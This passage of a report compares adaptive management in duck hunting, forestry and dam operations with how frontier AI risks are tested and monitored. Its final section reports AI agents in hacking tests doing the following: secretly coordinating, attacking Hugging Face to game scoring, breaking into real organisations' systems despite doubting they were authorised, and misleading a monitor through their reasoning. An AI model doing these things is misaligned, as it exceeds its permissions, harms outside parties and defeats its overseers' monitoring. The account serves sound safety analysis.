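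The Service still took the evidence into account. Its table specifies a stricter season at lower mallard counts, but the count has stayed above those levels. The Service has applied stricter rules to other ducks. Scaup, a group of diving ducks, had a restrictive season in 2024, and that year's count led to the same recommendation for 2025.

A new model can affect hunting limits more than a new count, as happened with pintails. For the 2022 season, the Service's strategy allowed hunters one pintail a day, based on a predicted population of 2.5 million. For 2025 it allowed three, although the latest count was only 1.97 million. Between those seasons, the Service and its partners developed a new population model and a new strategy.

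The Service has also changed the programme's goals and limits, sometimes at the request of the Flyway Councils, through which the states in each flyway coordinate their positions. In 2003 it agreed not to close the season when there were at least 5.5 million mallards in the middle of the continent, because its analysis suggested that closures above that level were unnecessary for a sustainable harvest. In 2008 it stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population. Subtracting them from the threshold would have lowered it to 5.25 million and made closures 70% more frequent, so the Service chose 4.75 million to keep the strategy's expected performance the same.

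According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2022), the Atlantic Flyway Council objected to using these mallards, saying that they did not represent the ducks its hunters shot and that a drought in the middle of the continent could restrict hunting in the east. The Service first gave the Atlantic states a separate plan based on eastern mallards. Since 2019, it has set their general duck season using counts of four other kinds of duck.

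More importantly, the Service changed its objective. In 2021 it still gave less value to any harvest expected to leave fewer than 8.5 million mallards in the middle of the continent. The 2024 report has no such goal, and the only objective is the largest long-term harvest. The old objective led to more cautious rules, and its removal matters more now that the population is well below 8.5 million. The models can predict how a season will affect the population, but people have to decide how many more ducks they want than the largest harvest requires.

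### What made learning possible

The yearly count was probably the most important condition. It let the Service check its predictions soon after each season, and the long record let it test new models against old data. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most of the flights in 2020 and 2021, the Service had to set seasons from predicted populations and could not update the weights.

The short list of models also helped. Each made a definite prediction, and the Service calculated in advance which season it would choose for any count. Dozens of models, or new rules every year, would have made it much harder to tell which idea had failed. The states and the Service also broadly agreed that they wanted a large, sustainable harvest, though they disagreed about closures and which ducks to count.

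Mistakes were fairly easy to reverse. Mallards breed every year, and their numbers in the middle of the continent rose from 6.3 million in 1993 to 11.1 million in 1999. An overly generous season could do some damage, but the Service could tighten the rules for the next one.

The Service also had the legal power to act, because the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918 lets people hunt these birds only when the government allows it. The Service can therefore shorten a season without first winning a hearing like the one that delayed Makena's withdrawal. The act also supports the collection of evidence. The Service's *Migratory Bird Hunting Activity and Harvest During 2025-26 Hunting Seasons* explains that its harvest surveys exist partly to meet the act's requirements.

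Some of these conditions are now weaker. In 2001 the Service acknowledged that its method assumed which model was best would stay the same or change only gradually. Drought and the loss of wetlands could break that assumption by reducing the number of ducks the land can support. The new model's yearly estimates should help the Service notice such a change, but they still rely heavily on data collected under earlier conditions.

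The mid-continent mallard population fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.6 million in 2024, and Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reported a further drop. Even so, HuntingLife reports that the Service is expected to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2027–28.

Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* quotes scientists who blame drought and habitat loss for the decline and say that habitat affects yearly changes in duck numbers far more than current hunting does. Hunting deaths could still be additive, because a fairly constant harvest can lower the population every year while changes in water cause most of the swings. But the scientists' view also implies that the Service controls only a small part of what it is trying to manage.

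In 2024 the working group that advises the Service warned that the pandemic and budget problems had made the decision process less resilient. The group was studying what would happen if the Service carried out its surveys less often.

The legal procedure has also changed. Until 2026, each year's hunting rules expired at the end of the season, and there could be no hunting the next year unless the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service acted. The Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) replaces the yearly rules with a memorandum issued every three years. The old process was cumbersome, and from 2018 to 2025 the Service published its final rules an average of only seven days before the season opened. The Service will still decide on harvest levels every year, and will update the memorandum early if its models indicate that a change is needed. But if it fails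 to act within the three years, the existing limits will apparently stay in force instead of expiring.

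## Adaptive management in the Northwest forests and at Glen Canyon Dam

The mallard programme had a yearly count and an agency with the power to act on it. Two other American programmes took up adaptive management in the 1990s under harder conditions. In the forests of the Pacific Northwest, the government set aside about 1.5 million acres as a testing ground but ran very few experiments there. At Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, it ran large experiments and learned a lot, but the groups with a stake in the river disagreed about what to do next.

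### Ten places to experiment

By the early 1990s, a dispute over logging had brought federal forestry in the Northwest close to a standstill. Environmentalists wanted to save the old forests where the northern spotted owl lives, while rural communities were losing income as logging declined. The Clinton administration tried to settle the dispute with the Northwest Forest Plan of 1994, which covers about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California.

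The plan started cautiously because most forest research had looked at single sites, and nobody knew how well it applied to a whole region. Stankey, Clark and Bormann's *Adaptive Management of Natural Resources* (2005) reports that about 80% of the region lies in reserves, and that the plan added restrictive rules called standards and guidelines. The plan's designers expected managers to revise both the reserves and the rules as they learned more, much as a drug regulator might widen a narrow first licence.

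Much of this learning was supposed to come from ten "adaptive management areas", which made up 6% of the land. Stankey, Bormann and Clark list each area's task in *Learning to Manage a Complex Ecosystem* (2006). At Little River in Oregon, managers were to look for ways to combine intensive timber production with healthy streamside habitat. At Applegate and Hayfork, they were to try partial cutting, controlled burning and gentler harvesting methods. Loggers had already taken most of the old forest at Finney and on the North Coast, so managers there were to work on restoring it.

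The areas were also places to test the plan's rules. To check a rule about logging beside streams, for example, managers could leave the usual strip of uncut trees along some streams, thin the trees along others, and compare water temperature and salmon numbers over several years. If the streams with thinned trees did as well as the others, the government could relax the rule across the region.

### Why so few experiments ran

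Stankey and colleagues reported in 2006 that managers had done "virtually no" testing of the standards and guidelines. The researchers, who came from the Forest Service and several universities, had interviewed 50 people, most of whom had worked on the programme, and surveyed more than 400 members of the public who had taken part in it.

One obstacle was that researchers had to show that an experiment was safe before they could run it. *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan* (Stankey, Bormann and colleagues, 2003), an earlier article on the evaluation, describes a proposal to compare ways of encouraging old-growth conditions beside streams. Fisheries biologists and regulators wanted sound evidence that it would not harm salmon, which the researcher could not provide without doing the experiment. They had good reason to be careful, because a mistake could have damaged a population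 already in trouble. But keeping the existing rules was also risky, because nobody had tested how well they protected the fish. A regulator of frontier AI would create the same catch-22 if it demanded proof of safety before allowing even limited use.

In 2000, the office that coordinated the plan issued guidance that let managers depart from the standards and guidelines in the ten areas under certain conditions. Stankey and colleagues concluded that restrictive laws and zealous regulators could not fully explain the lack of experiments. Managers also feared lawsuits, and their agencies did not reward them for taking risks.

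The areas also lacked money and staff. Funding began in 1994, but much of it disappeared in 1998, and the Forest Service's regional research station then stopped paying for the lead scientists it had assigned to the areas. Each area's coordinator at first worked on it nearly full time, but by the time of the interviews, most estimated that they spent only 20% to 25% of their time on it. They had received no training for the role and had no support staff.

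Poor communication made matters worse. The Forest Service's regional headquarters gave no instructions on how to run the areas because it wanted local staff to develop their own approaches. It did not explain this to the staff, who took its silence as a lack of interest.

Finally, nobody had to act on the results. The interviewees thought new information was very unlikely to change the standards and guidelines. Stankey and colleagues recommended that the agencies agree on what evidence would trigger a change, which they could have done before setting up the areas. Without such an agreement, a manager who ran an experiment immediately faced the costs and the risk of blame, for knowledge that might never affect a decision.

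The evaluators were not entirely independent. Two of them had led the creation of the lead-scientist programme, and more than half of the interviewees were coordinators or lead scientists. People in those jobs might be inclined to blame budgets and regulators for the lack of results. But they also criticised their own agencies for being risk-averse, and the absence of experiments is hard to dispute.

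Two large experiments did get started. At Five Rivers in Oregon, the Forest Service set out to compare three ways of managing roads, tree plantations and streams. It assigned each approach to four randomly chosen areas of about 1,300 acres to make differences in the land less likely to distort the result. The Blue River study covered 57,000 acres and tried an approach based on natural disturbances, such as fire, instead of the reserve system. It had no control area and nobody had repeated it, so its results would be harder to interpret. Still, both studies showed that managers could run large experiments on federal land.

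The plan as a whole did better than the ten areas. Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, found that formal review steps and a commitment to monitoring had worked better over the first ten years than setting land aside. Analysis of the monitoring data had led to new management priorities, which they counted as one completed cycle of learning. But monitoring a forest under one set of rules gives only indirect evidence about how it would have fared under another, and the ten areas were supposed to provide that comparison.

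As part of a broader revision of the plan, the Forest Service published a draft amendment in November 2024 and received more than 3,400 comments, but in 2025 it decided to issue a new draft (OPB, 2025). In March 2026 it announced further analysis and alternatives, with another comment period expected that summer (Bagett, 2026). According to a US Forest Service summary, the proposed amendment would end most of the special treatment of the ten areas and put them, with some exceptions, under the same provisions as "matrix" land, the ordinary category outside the reserves.

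The agency's research capacity is also shrinking. White (2026), in *US Forest Service releases long-awaited restructuring plan*, reports that the agency will close its regional headquarters in Portland and around 23 research facilities but keep laboratories in Seattle and Wenatchee.

### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, in northern Arizona, began holding back the Colorado River in 1963. Before then, spring floods carried sand through the Grand Canyon and piled it into bars along the banks. Rafters camp on these sandbars, and young native fish can shelter in the slack water behind them. The dam traps sand from upstream in its reservoir, Lake Powell. For decades, the water it released from deep in the lake was also too cold for the humpback chub, a rare native fish, to breed successfully in most of the main river.

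Tributaries below the dam still carry some sand into the river, and scientists thought an artificial flood could use it to rebuild the bars. They assumed that this sand stayed on the riverbed for years, so the timing of the flood would not matter much. In the spring of 1996, the dam's operators tested the idea by releasing about 45,000 cubic feet of water per second, more than the turbines can handle, for a week.

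Many of the bars grew within days, which looked like a success, but measurements showed that much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, not from the riverbed. Further research found that ordinary releases from the dam wash most new sand downstream within months. A flood at the wrong time could therefore use up the sand in old bars with little new sand to replace it.

Scientists changed the next experiments accordingly. The operators ran floods in November 2004 and March 2008, after tributaries had brought in new sand. The 2004 flood built bars mainly in the upper part of the canyon, where most of the new sand was. More sand was available in 2008, and that flood built bars more widely, but ordinary flows wore many of them down again within about six months. This suggested that floods would have to be frequent to maintain the bars.

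In 2012 the Interior Department, which runs the dam, adopted a plan that allowed repeated floods when there was enough sand, without a full environmental review each time. The department ran five floods under the plan between 2012 and 2018. The first flood, in 1996, had disproved an important assumption, and the operators used what they learned to design the later ones, which is how adaptive management is supposed to work. But it took 16 years for floods to become a regular policy.

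The results for native fish were harder to interpret. The 1996 flood had little lasting effect on them. The 2008 flood helped more young rainbow trout, a non-native species, survive below the dam. This was a threat to the native chub, because trout eat young chub and compete with them for food.

Managers had already tried removing the trout. From 2003 to 2006, crews removed more than 20,000 non-native fish, mostly rainbow trout, near the Little Colorado River, where most of the canyon's chub live. Trout numbers there fell sharply, and the number of adult chub in the canyon rose by about half between 2001 and 2008. But trout also declined in a stretch of river where crews had not removed any. Drought had meanwhile lowered Lake Powell, so the dam was releasing warmer water, which suits chub, and researchers could not tell how much the removals had helped.

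This was partly a problem of experimental design. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, point out that this stretch of river has only one dam, so scientists cannot change the flow at some dams and leave others alone for comparison. They have to check several models against what happens, as the Fish and Wildlife Service did with mallards. The Service could do this every year, whereas the dam's operators ran only three of these large floods from 1996 to 2008, each under different conditions.

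### Disagreement about what the river is for

In 1992 Congress told the Interior Department to run Glen Canyon Dam in ways that protect the Grand Canyon, while respecting existing agreements on sharing the river's water. A committee of about 25 members has advised the department since 1997. Its members represent federal agencies, states that use the river, Native American tribes, conservation groups, anglers, rafters and buyers of the dam's electricity.

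These groups want different things. During a large flood, some of the water bypasses the turbines without generating electricity. Anglers value the trout that threaten the chub. The Zuni people objected to killing fish near the mouth of the Little Colorado River, an area sacred to them. Better measurements could resolve the argument about where the sand came from, but not how much electricity to give up for a sandbar.

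The department also has to consider more than the canyon. In autumn 2021, tributaries had supplied enough sand for a flood, but the department decided against one because Lake Powell was so low. The next flood came in April 2023. The decision to wait may have been sensible during a severe drought. The department knew the sand was there, so the science had not failed.

Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe a more recent problem at the dam. As Lake Powell has fallen, the water below the dam has warmed, and non-native fish from the lake are more likely to pass through the dam. One of them, the smallmouth bass, could establish itself downstream, and nobody is sure how much damage it would do or which control measures would work. Johnson and Pine warn that officials in this position may demand a single authoritative prediction. They recommend writing down competing hypotheses,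 choosing monitoring that can distinguish between them, and deciding in advance how each result would change the response.

### How often the method gets past the planning stage

Three literature reviews tried to measure how often managers put adaptive management into practice. Westgate and colleagues searched for articles on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, selected those that emphasised adaptive management, and read them to see which claimed to carry it out. McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, examined articles from eight leading journals that discussed the method substantially. They mainly counted cases in which managers had acted, monitored the outcome and used the results in their next decision. Rist, Campbell and Frost (2013), in *Adaptive management: where are we now?*, reviewed papers from a single year.

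| Survey | Period | Articles reviewed | Articles reporting actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westgate and colleagues | 1978 to October 2011 | 1,336 | 61 (5%) |
| McFadden and colleagues | 2000 to 2009 | 96 | 13 (14%) |
| Rist and colleagues | 2009 | 187 | 15 (8%) |

Most of the articles never described an attempt to use adaptive management, so these percentages don't mean that it fails about nine times out of ten. More than half of the papers that Rist and colleagues reviewed merely recommended it, usually in passing, and one used the term only in its title.

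The 61 articles that Westgate and colleagues found described 54 separate projects. According to their abstract, published monitoring data supported only 13 of these. The results section reports quantitative results for 27 projects, and 13 that compared their results with a model of how the system worked. Depending on the count, about a quarter or half of the projects had published data to support them.

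Even the list of 13 is fairly generous, because it includes the Northwest Forest Plan. It also includes Glen Canyon and the waterfowl programme. Eight of the 13 had run for less than ten years, which may be too short for slow ecosystem changes to show up.

Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped develop adaptive management, came closer to measuring a failure rate. In a 1997 article quoted by Stankey and colleagues, he looked back on 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that he had taken part in over 20 years. Only seven had led to fairly large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed statistically. This is one scientist's experience, but it includes the total number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

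The surveys provide even less evidence on whether the method improves results. Of the 15 papers that Rist and colleagues classed as applications, nine reported success, one reported failure and five did not report an outcome. None compared adaptive management with another way of managing the same resource, and two of the 15 were computer simulations. Published work could also understate or overstate how often the method succeeds, because managers may not bother to write about successes and may prefer not to write about failures.

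Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, analysed federal court opinions on agencies' adaptive management plans up to the start of 2015. The courts found plans that lacked clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, or defined actions to take when a threshold was crossed. Fischman and Ruhl call this "AM-lite", because an agency promises to adapt but leaves out the steps that would make it learn. Plans that end up in court are probably worse, or at least more controversial, than average. But the judges examined what agencies had committed to do, which a survey of journal articles can easily miss.

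### Weak methods or weak incentives?

One explanation for this record is technical. Ecosystems are complicated, experiments are hard to control, and managers may choose poor models or monitor the wrong things. If these are the main problems, better science should fix them.

Walters put more of the blame on institutions. As Johnson and Pine summarise his argument, agencies avoid experimental policies, spend too little on monitoring and lack leaders who will see a difficult programme through. Johnson and Pine add that officials have reasons to avoid experiments. An official who publicly states a hypothesis may turn out to be wrong, and the knowledge gained may only help a successor. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so their leaders become less suited to running experiments. Officials can be cautious without being ignorant or dishonest, because caution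 is a reasonable response to their incentives.

The Northwest Forest Plan fits this explanation well. Most of the planned tests never began, so their design can hardly have been the main problem. The Five Rivers study also shows that the Forest Service could design a good test. Managers lacked money, support and a reason to take the risk.

Glen Canyon fits less well, because scientists there openly reported that the theory behind the first flood was wrong, and the operators changed the later floods. There were also serious technical problems, especially in working out what had helped the chub. Much of the remaining difficulty came from a conflict over values, which would have existed even if every official had been eager to admit mistakes.

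The mallard programme is a partial counterexample, because the Fish and Wildlife Service publicly corrected its method. But hunters kept their liberal season, so the admission did the Service little harm. Agencies may be much more willing to correct a mistake when nobody loses anything by the correction.

There is also some evidence that simpler methods help. McFadden and colleagues compared two schools of adaptive management. In the first, which they illustrate with Glen Canyon, managers try to build a shared understanding of the whole ecosystem before setting objectives, and often produce complex models. In the second, managers settle the objectives and possible actions first, then build only the models they need to choose between those actions, as waterfowl managers have done. Managers had put adaptive management into practice in seven of the 23 articles from the simpler school and five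 of the 46 from the more complex one. With so few cases the difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that models built for a specific decision would be more likely to affect what managers do.

Incentives therefore seem to explain more of the failures than technical weakness does, though Johnson and Pine have not proved it. They argue from experience and earlier research, without new data. Rist and colleagues also object that high costs, rigid institutions and uncooperative stakeholders can undermine any kind of management. Showing that these problems affect adaptive management more would require comparing it with the alternatives, which hardly anyone has done.

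Johnson and Pine also argue that agencies often choose the wrong problems for adaptive management. Before an agency calls a programme adaptive, they would have it answer in writing whether it has the legal authority to act, whether it will face the same decision repeatedly, whether the people involved can compromise on objectives, and whether it can change course if the evidence calls for it. If any answer is no, they recommend another approach. They also advise against using adaptive management for deep uncertainty, because people may be unable to think of the rival hypotheses it needs.

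The Northwest areas were weak on the last question because hardly anyone expected the results to change the rules. At Glen Canyon, the difficult question was the one about compromise.

### Projects that worked

Supporters of adaptive management can reasonably say that its reputation suffers because of programmes that never really applied it. Westgate and colleagues found that the term was overused, but that a small and growing number of projects had applied the method well to complex problems.

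Several of these were in New Zealand. Over eight years, conservationists tried four ways of managing hihi, a rare songbird they had reintroduced to Mokoia Island. The reintroduction failed, but they learned useful information about what the birds needed. Another eight-year project compared two approaches to predator control to test competing hypotheses about the kokako, also a native bird.

Bird projects like these have some advantages over projects that manage a river or a region's forests. They deal with one species, and managers can see fairly soon whether the birds are breeding. Rist and colleagues suggest that adaptive management may work best on small, simple systems where managers can try contrasting treatments side by side. Yet people often recommend it for very different problems, and 24 of the papers Rist and colleagues reviewed discussed it as a response to climate change.

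Larger experiments can be affordable if managers build them into work already under way. Westgate and colleagues describe a study of logging methods in which researchers arranged their comparisons around timber harvests that would have taken place anyway. This kept costs down and meant the researchers did not have to persuade anyone to cut trees for an experiment.

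## What tests and early use reveal about a frontier model's risks

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer can test the model's abilities, try to break its safeguards, and look for signs that it will act against instructions. After release, the developer can see how people use it. A regulator would have to base its first decision on the tests alone. Biological weapons and hacking, two of the dangers that worry developers most, show how far those tests can be trusted and what later evidence adds.

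### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it could help somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, sets capability thresholds. A model must have stricter protections if it reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is well below it.

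Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter protections. It could not yet conclude the same about Opus 4, so it applied them as a precaution. It ruled out the need for a still higher level of protection.

Under the old standard, Anthropic relied mainly on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. For Opus 4 it added classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. It also began looking for jailbreaks, which are tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The company said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

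This resembles conditional approval, except that Anthropic acted as both developer and regulator. It set no public deadline for answering the question, and nobody outside the company had to agree with the answer.

### Two thresholds for biology

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The company explains its judgments in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models.

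Since June 2026 Anthropic has also offered its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with some safeguards lifted. Mythos is available only to selected organisations, much like a drug with a narrow first licence.

The table shows how the judgments changed. The entries for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's system cards, and those for Mythos 5.2 come from Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

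| Model | Date | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Reached | Not reached, with "some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Reached by earlier versions | Not reached |

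Opus 4 predates the CB-1 and CB-2 labels, so its row shows the nearest equivalents. In about a year, the question of whether models reached the lower level, CB-1, was settled, and the same question about CB-2 became difficult. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could already significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The decision on Mythos 5.2 relied partly on an exercise in which teams used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature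 and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new or which details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have put it above. The complaint is fair, because adaptive licensing depends on naming such results in advance, and a developer that has not named them can always describe the latest rise in ability as modest. Mowshowitz also doubted that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

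MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the decision rested mostly on exercises with people, in which the model failed to show good strategic judgment or expert-level ideas. Such exercises are probably more realistic than automated tests, but they take time and require scarce experts, and Anthropic now releases a new version every two or three months.

The threshold has also moved. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but now requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but the new version sounds harder to reach. It appeared in a system card published less than two weeks before Mythos 5 launched.

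### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on the lower threshold comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the laboratory work involved. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

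The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no technical instruction. Their tasks represented the main steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4, ran without safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

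Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, and tended to get further in the tasks they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

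The result still matters because computer-based tests had suggested that AI would help novices much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator that saw only those scores might have badly overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

The trial was extremely quick by the standards of drug regulation. It started about a month after the release of Opus 4 and reported results in February 2026, whereas Makena's confirmatory trial took about nine years. But by then Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4 with more capable models, and four months later it was treating Mythos 5 as having passed the lower threshold. Users also get better at asking for help, and other developers build specialised biology tools. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result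 as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and concluded that biosecurity policy must adapt to continuous testing with people in real laboratories.

A permanent trial that switched to new models as they appeared would keep up better with new releases. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, but their trial ended about two weeks later. The trial received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it. A regulator could pay for such trials itself.

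### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, each taking many steps on its own to complete a task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the exercises. Some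 agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then went ahead.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that people in the company had seen early signs. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents in training were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed some of the gaps. But the leaders handling that problem did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating, and the exercises resumed.

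The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. By then, the agents had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Investigators linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

The harm happened during testing, before any decision about release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a prototype the company did not intend to release. The closest comparison in drug regulation would be a laboratory accident. A licence that covered only sale to the public would not have prevented it, and a rule requiring more hacking tests before release could have increased the risk unless it also set conditions for running them safely.

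### What Anthropic found in its old records

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic made a similar discovery. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The company found the cases by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did and wrote during a test.

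That search missed some transcripts. In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had since released Opus 4.6 and its successors, with evidence of the break-in in its own files. After this discovery, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

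In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but the partner's system was misconfigured, so the model could reach real targets. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

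At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it changed its view. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did or had goals of their own.

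Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The incidents led to a better test and possibly to better models, as they should in an adaptive system, but Anthropic discovered the gap in its testing only through incidents that involved outsiders' computers.

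Other testers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

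### Limits of testing before release

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company realises. In the hacking incidents, by contrast, models mistook the real world for a test. Both problems make results hard to interpret. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nobody can tell from this how often they would do the same to a real company.

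Developers partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but this can also mislead them. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

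Tools added after the tests can make a model more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's first report on AI trends, summarised by techUK, found that models become more useful for biological design when they can search for information and run code. Some customers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. Standard tests can miss the effects of fine-tuning, as they did with the models tuned to sound warm. A regulator would need to decide which of these changes require a new test, since it could hardly repeat the whole assessment for each one.

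Testing is still useful despite these limits. Tests before release correctly showed that Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, so Anthropic restricted access to it. Tests are better at finding what a model can do than at predicting what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. A test that fails to find an ability is also weaker evidence than one that finds it.

### What monitoring after release catches

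Release quickly reveals whether safeguards block too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model. Across all topics, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught many harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. It continued to block riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

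This closely resembles adaptive licensing, with a cautious start and wider use two months later. But evidence for widening access was easier to collect than evidence against it, because biologists who cannot get answers to ordinary questions will complain and people who get dangerous help will keep quiet. Anthropic also warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. The company could therefore measure how much its safeguards obstructed legitimate work much better than how much harm they prevented, and a regulator that widened access on the same evidence would tend to widen it too far.

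Monitoring catches some serious misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025 and could investigate it because Claude was running on the company's own computers. If the hackers had run a model with published weights on their own computers, there would have been no central record to search.

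A report like this cannot show how common misuse is. It covers an operation the developer noticed and chose to disclose, and nobody knows how many others the developer missed. If a company reports more misuse this year than last, attackers may have become more active, or its investigators may have become better at finding them. A few months without reported misuse after release would be similarly hard to interpret, particularly as evidence about a catastrophe that a model might make possible only once.

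Drug regulators can get evidence that does not come from the manufacturer. Doctors, for example, reported the clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine through public systems. Mallard managers also do their own count. With AI, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI's investigation traced the attack to the company's own agents. Even the developer may not keep the records for long. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable 5 launched, users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. The January break-in took about seven months to find, and if it had happened in a customer's session, a 30-day record would have been gone by then.

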